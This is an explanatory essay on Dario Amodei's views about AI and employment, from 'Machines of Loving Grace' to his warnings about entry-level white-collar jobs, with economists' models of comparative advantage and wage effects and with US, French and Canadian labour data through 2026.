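# Dario Amodei on Work and Meaning, from "Machines of Loving Grace" to His Warnings of Job Loss

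## What question does the essay's closing section try to answer?

"Machines of Loving Grace" is an essay about how good life could become if very capable AI arrives and nothing goes badly wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published it in October 2024. Most of it concerns medicine, poverty and government. The short closing section is about work, and how people would support themselves and find meaning if AI did everything better than they could.

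Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, worked at Google Brain, and then became head of research at OpenAI, where he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. In 2021, he and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. The company makes the AI model Claude and does a lot of research on reducing the risks of AI.

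### Why he wrote about benefits

That research had given Amodei a reputation as a pessimist, a label he rejects in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He says he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

He also explains why he had said so little about that future before. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever anyone says, while the risks depend on what people do, so his effort counts for more when he works on the risks. He thinks the head of an AI company sounds like a propagandist when praising AI, and he dislikes hearing colleagues talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject seem unreal to most listeners. He wrote the essay anyway because he believes fear alone will not motivate people and they need something to fight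 for.

Amodei sells the technology he is writing about, so readers still have reason to suspect propaganda, even though he raised that suspicion himself. But he is fairly open about how much of the essay is guesswork. He claims professional experience in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur in economic development, and claims no expertise in the economics of work. He hopes that a group of specialists, including economists, will one day write a better version.

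The essay covers five subjects: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. For each, Amodei asks what could happen in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set timing aside. If it came in 2026, the period would end between 2031 and 2036.

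### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds vague and weighed down by science fiction. He has in mind a system, probably similar to today's language models, that meets these conditions:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
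- It has every channel open to a person working remotely: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
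- The resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join together on one.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". For work, the other conditions in his definition may matter as much as the Nobel-level intelligence. Together they describe a remote employee who never needs supervision and whom a company can copy a million times. This employee has no body, and Amodei expects people to keep an advantage longest in physical work.

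### What intelligence cannot do by itself

Amodei rejects the view that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the view that it would add very little because real-world data and social habits already limit the pace of progress. To find a position between them, he borrows a question from economics. Economists ask how much extra output one more unit of labour, land or capital would bring, and the answer depends on what else is in short supply. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, which means working out what else would be in short supply once intelligence is plentiful.

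Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Physical processes take time, since cells need to grow and experiments often have to be done one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many clever theories but too few measurements to decide between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Human institutions and habits also slow progress, for example through clinical trial law or people's unwillingness to change. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

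He applies the list to biology. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten times. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments and new equipment take time and rarely work at the first attempt. But he expects most of the limits to loosen gradually as AI finds ways around them. For example, an AI system might develop a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments, or help to improve the clinical trial system.

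The same reasoning applies to jobs. Whatever remains scarce when intelligence is abundant becomes more valuable, and people who can supply it will have work. If AI later overcomes that scarcity too, that work will disappear. Amodei is therefore hopeful about employment in the short term but doubtful about it in the long term.

### Two questions, one of them harder

In the closing section, Amodei tries to answer an imagined objector who asks "how will humans have meaning?" and, almost as an afterthought, "how will they survive economically?" The objector asks this even after granting that the essay's other four subjects have turned out well, with most disease beaten, poverty and inequality reduced, and liberal democracy the dominant form of government.

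The economic problem and the problem of meaning are separate. A struggling actor can have plenty of purpose and no income, and a retired teacher on a good pension may or may not have a purpose. So a government could solve the economic problem with a generous payment to everyone without solving the problem of meaning.

Amodei defines the economic question narrowly, as whether most or all people could become unable to contribute anything useful to a sufficiently advanced AI economy. He distinguishes this from inequality. In the section on poverty, he postpones inequality of wealth, which he considers a harder problem than unequal access to new medicines, to the section on work and meaning. But there he mentions inequality mainly to set it aside, and refers back to the section on poverty. The essay gives little direct attention to who would own the AI systems and so collect the income from them.

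The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026) describe two possible futures in *Beyond Job Displacement*. In one, new work replaces old work, and the difficulty is moving people into the new work while wages and the demand for particular skills shift quickly. In the other, machines are so capable and cheap that human expertise loses its economic value, and the difficulty is keeping a democracy stable when the labour market no longer spreads income widely. Amodei's economic question in 2024 was about the second future. His later forecasts about office jobs start closer to the first, since a wave of layoffs can happen whether or not new work eventually appears.

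Amodei calls work and meaning a more difficult subject than the other four, though he says he isn't necessarily more pessimistic about it. He considers it fuzzier because societies tend to settle such questions slowly, without anyone deciding them centrally. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers trying to imagine modern life. They might have thought that life would be meaningless without the hunt and its religious rituals. They might also have been unable to see how a mechanised economy could provide for everyone, or what use a person would be in one.

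The comparison covers both of his questions, and it is good support for the claim that people in one kind of economy are bad at imagining the next. It is weaker as a reason for hope, because industrial machines needed people to build, run and repair them, and the economic question is whether powerful AI would need anyone.

Amodei writes that the section is short because of "a lack of clear answers", not because he is indifferent. He gives no dates or quantities for work, only a "short term" and a "long run", whereas for biology he offers a rate of progress and a list of diseases.

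Amodei finds the economic question harder than the question of meaning. He is satisfied with his answer on meaning, which is that people already enjoy and value many things that others do better. On the economy, he expects people to remain useful for a while, but then sees a need for some arrangement that nobody has yet described well. By June 2026 his emphasis had shifted, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls the need for meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than the need for income. This is compatible with his earlier judgement, since the harder question need not be the more important one.

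### The economist's vocabulary

Arguments about the economic question use several terms. A producer has an *absolute advantage* if it can make more of something than another producer with the same input. A chef who chops sixty onions in an hour has an absolute advantage over an assistant who chops thirty. *Opportunity cost* is what a producer gives up by making one thing instead of another. If the chef could have cooked six dishes in that hour, the opportunity cost of chopping sixty onions is six dishes. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a task if its opportunity cost there is lower than another producer's, even if the other is better at every task. If the assistant could have cooked only one dish in the hour, the assistant gives up one dish to chop thirty onions while the chef gives up three, so the assistant should do the chopping.

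A technology is a *substitute* for workers when it does their tasks instead of them, as a ticket machine does the work of a booking clerk. It is a *complement* when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of a lawyer who can put more care into strategy because software reviews the routine documents. Gans adds that the same software might leave less legal work to do and fewer lawyers doing it.

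Which of these happens depends partly on demand. The *Jevons effect* is a rise in the total use of a resource that occurs when greater efficiency makes its product cheaper and people buy more of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, traces the idea to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. In debates about AI, the resource is human labour. If AI lets each solicitor draw up ten times as many wills, a town will need more solicitors only if the lower price increases demand for wills more than tenfold.

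*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI, which a shop pays for when its chatbot answers customers. An *entry-level white-collar job* is a junior office job in a field such as law, finance, consulting or software, like a trainee's job checking contracts. *Job displacement* means that workers lose jobs because AI does the work, as when an insurer installs an AI system and closes its claims desk. Displacement is *enduring* if demand for human labour stays lower afterwards, so that other employers the claims handlers turn to also need fewer people.

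Two proposals for sharing income come up repeatedly. A *universal basic income* is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work, so a nurse and her unemployed brother would get the same amount each month. A *universal capital account* is an investment account for every citizen, meant to give each a share in economic growth. For example, a child might receive a small fund of company shares at birth and draw on it as an adult.

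### His main statements, by date

Amodei has returned to these questions several times since the essay, and the press has kept reporting his warning. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated it on 25 November 2026.

- October 2024: In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei argued that comparative advantage would keep people in work for a time but not indefinitely, and that meaning does not depend on economic value.
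- May 2025: In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
- January 2026: Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on risks, repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. Amodei listed economic disruption, through mass unemployment or concentrated wealth, as one of five dangers. He also stood by his jobs forecast, as Fortune (2026) reported.
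- May 2026: At an Anthropic event for the financial industry in New York, Lichtenberg heard him say that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time. He had made the same argument in 2024. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".
- June 2026: In "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite every effort to prevent it, and proposed policies to slow that loss and support people's incomes.

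## How long would comparative advantage keep people in work?

Amodei gives no number of years. In the 2024 essay, Amodei describes a sequence with three stages:

- AI is better than people at 90% of a job. People do the other 10% and produce much more, so their pay rises and nearly everyone stays in work.
- AI is better at everything, but it is still expensive at some tasks, or it runs on different resources from people. Comparative advantage still gives people something to do.
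- AI is so cheap and so broadly capable that comparative advantage no longer helps, and the present economic system stops making sense.

Amodei thinks ordinary employment could last "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. How long it lasts depends mainly on what AI costs to run and how much of it a company needs to replace a person.

### When AI does most of a job

Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to write a report, and AI learns to do nine hours of that work. The consultant can then finish ten reports in the time one used to take.

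Suppose a firm's 100 consultants each wrote one report a day, and AI now lets each of them write 10. If customers want 1,000 reports a day, all 100 consultants keep their jobs. If customers want only 300, the firm needs 30 consultants, and employment falls by 70%.

If AI's share of the work costs almost nothing, competition could push the price of a report down by about 90%. Customers would then buy ten times as many only if they kept spending as much on reports as before. That is plausible for software, where many companies have a long list of things they want to build, but much less so for tax returns, because a household needs only one a year.

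Amodei is talking about the whole economy, so the 70 redundant consultants don't refute him. He expects AI to create new jobs that complement it, and the consultants might find work in those. But the remaining 10% of a job expands only if people want the extra output.

In May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei added an idea from computer science called Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. Even if AI finishes its nine hours of work in a second, the report still takes an hour because the consultant needs that long to do the rest. This makes the consultant's time valuable, but it also gives the firm a strong reason to automate that last hour. If AI takes over half of it, demand has to double again to keep the same people employed. By the time AI does 99% of the work, demand has to be a hundred times what it was at the start.

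### When AI is better at everything

Now suppose there are only two kinds of work, analysis and care. An hour of compute produces either 1,000 analyses or 100 units of care. In an hour, a person produces either one analysis or one unit of care. AI has an absolute advantage in both, but it gives up ten analyses for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care, and it makes sense for people to specialise in it.

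AI can do an hour of a carer's work with a hundredth of an hour of compute, so nobody will pay a carer more per hour than that compute costs. The carer can earn at most $20 an hour if compute costs $2,000 an hour, and at most $1 if the price of compute falls to $100.

The carer has the same comparative advantage in both cases. Comparative advantage determines who does which work but doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

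Hiring someone also has costs, such as finding the person, explaining the job and checking the result. Suppose these come to $2 an hour. At the higher price of compute, the carer can still earn up to $18 an hour. At the lower price, the carer has no work, because nobody will spend $2 to arrange a trade that saves $1.

The fall in the carer's hourly pay from $20 to $1 may be less severe than it looks, because cheaper compute also lowers the price of what AI makes. The price of an analysis falls from $2 to 10 cents, so an hour's pay still buys ten. But the carer can afford less of anything that cheap AI doesn't make cheaper, and the most important of these is probably rent.

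### Will compute stay scarce?

Seven months before Amodei's essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. His reason was that compute is limited at any moment, and human brains don't use any of it.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would waste $1,000. So the human doctor keeps the job, even though AI is five times better at it.

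Many readers replied that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. This makes the most valuable uses of compute even more valuable, he argues, so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else keeps rising. Econlib published a similar argument, that demand for compute grows faster than its unit cost falls.

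I think the weak point is the $2,000, because Smith's example holds the value of engineering fixed. If more and more compute goes into engineering while the number of doctors stays the same, an extra hour of engineering will eventually be worth less than an extra hour of medicine, and some of the compute will move into medicine. Smith is right that compute will always have an opportunity cost, but this doesn't keep AI out of any particular job.

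Smith's claim is also more modest than his title. When he reposted the piece two years later, he stressed that jobs are safe only if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute does this, but energy and land don't, because people need them too. He compares the danger to what happened to horses. They were still good at pulling loads when motor vehicles arrived, but city land and their keepers' time had become more valuable in other uses. Smith therefore favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use. He also thinks chip factories may be a natural limit, since the cost of building one has been doubling about every four years.

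So Smith and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Smith says comparative advantage could protect people indefinitely if AI stays scarce enough, and Amodei expects it won't.

### What economists' models add

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all work given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. He discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

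He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, only AI's half would grow, and the human half would hold back the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, whatever people's comparative advantage is. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only while they do it more cheaply than AI could.

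If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + C)

where Q is the amount of compute, C is the amount of compute it would take to do everything that people do, and A is the value of one unit of compute. The plus sign is the important part. In a typical economy before such AI, compute and labour multiply each other, so more computers make an hour of human work more valuable. Once they merely add, more computers make no difference to the value of that hour. AI has changed from a complement to a substitute.

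A person's wage is then A multiplied by the compute needed to replace them, in whichever task that amount is largest. In the care example, this rule gives the carer a hundredth of the price of an hour of compute. Wages stop growing with the economy but don't fall to zero. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed.

Labour's share of income is C / (Q + C), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. If C is 1 and Q grows from 1 to 99, the share drops from 50% to 1% without anyone's wage falling. This could take a long time. By Restrepo's rough figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, while one human brain performs at least 10¹⁶. Eight billion brains together therefore still perform far more operations a second than all the world's computers.

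Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, but they point out that today's economy is already partly automated. Going from partial to full automation could lower wages, especially if AI takes over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

They also question how fast compute will grow. The price of microprocessors of a given quality fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. This is good evidence for Smith's side. However, they report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. A person's wage depends on both the price of compute and how much compute it takes to replace them, and a shortage of chips props up only the price. In the care example, if AI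 becomes ten times better at care while compute still costs $2,000 an hour, the most a carer can earn drops from $20 to $2. AI is then a thousand times better than the person at both tasks, so the person has no comparative advantage in either.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages on the way there. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI automates increasingly complex ones. At first, wages rise because the economy becomes more productive, but at higher levels of automation they fall because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. If task complexity has an upper limit, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, but wages rise forever if there is no limit and enough very hard tasks remain.

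Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, following a forecast that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The timing is an assumption, so the simulations can't be used to predict when wages would collapse. But they suggest that wages can rise for years before collapsing, so rising pay is poor evidence that workers are safe. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, adds that wages may decline even without full automation if AI advances too quickly. That is a problem for Amodei's 90% argument, in which pay rises as long as people still have something to do.

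### Why AI may differ from farm machinery

In January 2026, Amodei retold the 90% argument as a history of farming. Better ploughs made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, and farmers did more of the remaining work and earned more. Finally, combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the figure is now in the low single digits. But people moved to factories and later to offices, and wages kept rising.

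Amodei says he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, and gives four reasons.

In about two years, AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers. Workers can't retrain that quickly. Amodei accepts that this speed alone makes the transition more painful but doesn't prevent an eventual recovery.

Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so graduates could move to the other fields if a machine took over only one. But AI is advancing in all of them at once, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

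I think this is the strongest of the four reasons. Critics had accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. He can agree that the amount of work is unlimited and still worry that AI will do the new work too. Farm workers could move to factories because threshing machines couldn't do factory work.

Amodei sees AI progressing from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one, and expects the same in other office work. He fears that it will first replace people of lower intellectual ability, whatever their profession, so that learning a different trade won't help them. They could then become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

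In 2024, Amodei suggested that AI might "level the playing field" between people. That view and his later one could both be true at different times, since a tool can help a weak programmer catch up before it replaces that programmer. But his emphasis has clearly changed, and he offers little evidence from outside coding.

Older machines left gaps for people to fill. If a machine makes widgets but someone has to load it, and loading takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, workers can make a hundred times as many. AI companies quickly fix gaps in what their models can do by looking for them, collecting examples and training the next model on those examples. Amodei gives the example of early image generators, which drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

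He says companies fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within a few months. The example of fingers is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but the speed matters for the 90% argument because people need time to move into the remaining 10% before AI learns to do that too.

### His replies to four objections

One objection is that companies will be slow to adopt AI. Amodei agrees that some will take years, and says he allowed for this in his forecast about entry-level jobs. But he thinks slow adoption will only postpone the effect on jobs. He says businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups will either help the slow companies adopt it or take their customers.

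This is reasonable about habits, but it leaves out cost. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The result may not carry over to office work, where a company can often rent a general-purpose model instead of building a special system. But it does show that a task can remain too expensive to automate for much longer than five years after AI becomes able to do it.

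Another objection is that people will move into physical work. Amodei's view has changed most on this point. In 2024, he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time", perhaps even an absolute one. By 2026, he was "not sure how safe" such work was. He points out that machines already do much of manufacturing and will soon do much of driving, and that powerful AI could speed up robot design and then control the robots.

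He may be right, but he gives no figures for the cost of robots or how fast factories could build them. His own 2024 list of limits on intelligence began with the time physical processes take. He argues more convincingly that even if AI disrupted only cognitive work, the disruption would be larger and faster than any before it. Plumbers might keep their jobs, but many former office workers would be competing to enter the trade.

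People might also keep work because others want a human to do it. This preference can be a matter of taste, as in chess, where people still watch human champions even though computers have been better than any person for decades. It can also be moral, as when people think that only a human judge should send someone to prison. These preferences don't depend on comparative advantage, so they could last even if AI became almost free.

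Amodei is less certain about this objection, though still sceptical. He says that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist, and that his sister found Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. One family's experience with his own company's product is weak evidence. Restrepo makes a similar case by asking whether parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. They probably wouldn't, but sport is different because, as Thompson and colleagues note, spectators are partly paying to see human struggle. Tastes and moral views can also change as AI improves. Amodei's best point is that nearly everyone would need work, and there are only so many jobs for athletes and judges.

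The last objection Amodei answers is comparative advantage, which he had relied on in 2024. He now says the logic "starts to break down" if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Tiny transaction costs could make trading with people pointless, and their wages could be very low even if they still had something to offer.

The care example supports him on both points, but only when compute is cheap. AI is a thousand times better at analysis in both versions of the example, yet the carer still earns a living when compute costs $2,000 an hour. In Restrepo's model, which has no transaction costs, wages stay higher than they were before such AI. So a huge gap in productivity isn't enough to put people out of work. Replacing a person with AI must also cost less than the person needs to live on, or less than the transaction costs of hiring them.

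## What did Amodei warn of in 2025, and what do the data show?

In May 2025, eight months before he gave those reasons and replies, Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

He attached no probability to "could", so low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. But he clearly meant more than a remote possibility, because he accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He also described a future that Axios called "very possible", in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget balances and "20% of people don't have jobs". People usually lose work in large numbers when the economy shrinks, but in this scenario they would lose it while the economy grew rapidly.

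Axios also described how this might happen. Employers would first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their staff with AI. If that is right, the earliest signs should appear in hiring, well before mass layoffs.

### Wipe out, displace or disrupt

Axios used the phrase "wipe out" in its summary of the forecast, not in a direct quotation, so the wording may not be Amodei's. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that he had predicted AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and a few paragraphs later he referred to them "being disrupted".

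These verbs mean different things. An accountancy firm with ten trainees who check invoices could wipe out those jobs without dismissing anyone, by promoting the trainees and not replacing them. If AI displaces the trainees, they lose their jobs, though they may find others. If it only disrupts the jobs, the firm may still employ ten trainees, who now supervise software. By early 2026, AI had arguably disrupted some software engineers' jobs in this way, though the engineers still had their jobs.

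News reports have blurred the forecast further. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, left "entry-level" out of the headline but included it in the summary, which says "disrupt". Amodei hadn't forecast that AI would wipe out half of all jobs, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that idea "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

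Amodei himself corrected another misreading in January 2026. Some people had missed the time range and thought he was saying that AI was already displacing workers. He agreed that it probably wasn't.

### How many people would be out of work?

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer in *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* that the US has 170 million workers. These figures imply that about 7 million people were unemployed.

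- At 10% unemployment, 17 million people would be out of work, about 10 million more than in June 2026.
- At 20%, 34 million would be out of work, about 27 million more.

For comparison, Edwards says that 22.5 million people lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, and that the labour market took three years to recover.

Amodei didn't say how many entry-level office jobs there are, but we can work out how many there would have to be for the loss of half of them to account for this. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts knowledge workers, a broad category, at 62.2% of all US workers. That is about 100 million employed people.

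For the loss of half of all entry-level jobs to add 10 million people to unemployment, there would have to be 20 million such jobs. About one knowledge worker in five would then be in an entry-level job, which is believable. But this assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another. If half of them do, the share has to be two in five.

Even if nobody who lost a job found new work, losing half of entry-level jobs would add 27 million unemployed people only if there were 54 million such jobs. That would be more than half of all knowledge work, which isn't believable. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to take many experienced workers' jobs, or people who lost their jobs would have to cut their spending so much that shops and restaurants laid off staff too.

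Amodei may well expect the losses to spread to more senior jobs. He wrote in January that powerful AI would be technologically capable of doing most or all jobs, and that he expected it in much less than five years. If so, the upper end of his unemployment range depends on a much bigger change than the loss of half of junior office jobs.

Edwards thinks the jobs exposed to AI employ too few people for AI to cause mass unemployment, and points out that most of the 170 million don't work in AI or technology. This is a good reply to someone who generalises from software firms. It is less convincing if AI can also do law, finance and administration, because knowledge work employs far more people than the technology industry.

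### The objections

Economists' main objection in 2025 was that Amodei had assumed a fixed amount of work, an error known as the "lump of labour" fallacy. This objection applies to his unemployment figure, since an economist could accept that half of junior office jobs will disappear and still expect low unemployment, as long as people find other work.

In 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more optimistic case from history, writing that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That may be true, but the prosperity took generations to arrive, and a lamplighter who lost his job at 50 didn't live to enjoy most of it. Amodei's warning is about a much shorter period, of five years.

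Other critics accused Amodei of hype. He gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting Claude, and an employer might hear a warning that AI can replace half of its junior staff as a sales pitch. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction, and replied that sceptics should ask themselves "what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare for job losses, but it doesn't make them more likely. He also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which is some evidence that he wasn't just promoting his product.

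### Young workers in the United States

Axios supported the warning with recent layoffs, including 6,000 at Microsoft and 1,500 at Walmart. Such announcements are poor evidence. Edwards notes that a company may cut jobs for several reasons at once, such as overhiring during the pandemic, and has an incentive to mention AI because investors like to hear it.

Payroll records are more useful. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily AI could do their tasks, and follows employment in each group until June 2026.

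They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations now have about 89 and the others about 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others.

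This doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are unemployed. Someone who becomes an electrician because no software firm is hiring has a job, but still widens the gap by lowering employment in software and raising it among electricians. Across all occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, although it had grown in every older age group.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, as in the first step of Axios' sequence. It was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points in 11 months. If it kept widening at that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is short of half even by this generous measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such forecast, and Amodei expects the effect to speed up.

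Edwards suspects that interest rates, rather than AI, explain most of young people's difficulties in the job market. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in spring 2022, and the labour market started to weaken about three months later. When many people are looking for work, employers can demand experience for jobs that didn't require it before, which makes it harder for beginners to get hired.

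That explains why young people in general are struggling, but it explains less well why the trouble is concentrated in certain occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and that it remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising in those where people use it to help with their own work.

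Still, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample, which contains few small firms. The researchers therefore describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of it, but nobody knows how much.

### France and Canada

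In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026). The fall amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the drop in junior hiring in office occupations at 28%.

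But fewer contracts are ending too. A firm that used to hire 15 people a year and lose 15 stays the same size if it now hires 10 and loses 10. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Existing employees are keeping their jobs, but job seekers are finding it harder to get hired.

The Canadian evidence gives less support to the idea that AI is responsible. Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. But it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for graduates, and the reverse should be true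 if AI were mainly replacing junior office staff.

### Anthropic's own economist

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. It drew on 18 months of the company's research. He noted that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that the employment rate among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades.

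According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also compared occupations and found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. If AI were replacing workers, it should have. McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. There is no occupation on the US Labor Department's list in which Claude can handle every task, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

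This comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. McCrory could therefore miss many of the people whom weak hiring hurts most, although he acknowledges that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened. But the overall unemployment rate does include graduates who are looking for work, and it was still only 4.2%.

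The evidence so far is consistent with a real problem for people starting their careers. Mass unemployment would require experienced workers to lose their jobs in large numbers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among them.

Lichtenberg sees a sharp tension between McCrory and Amodei. They do differ about the near future, since McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. But the period Amodei's warning covers runs for almost three more years. If McCrory is right, unemployment would have to more than double in that time to reach even 10%.

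### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, McCrory, Anton Korinek and other economists at Anthropic published a model of how AI might change the US economy by 2030. The figures below come from Anthropic and the Axios article *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks using AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
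| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | little effect | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| White-collar employment | little effect | down about 4% | down more than 20% |
| Workers' share of income (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, comes from the extreme scenario, the only one of the three that reaches Amodei's range, though it stays near the bottom. It resembles the future he sketched in 2025, with growth of 15% a year alongside mass joblessness. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require self-improving AI that businesses adopt quickly.

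The model can also be used to check the link between his two figures. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12% after more than a fifth of white-collar jobs disappear. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would eliminate that many jobs only if at least two in five white-collar jobs were entry-level.

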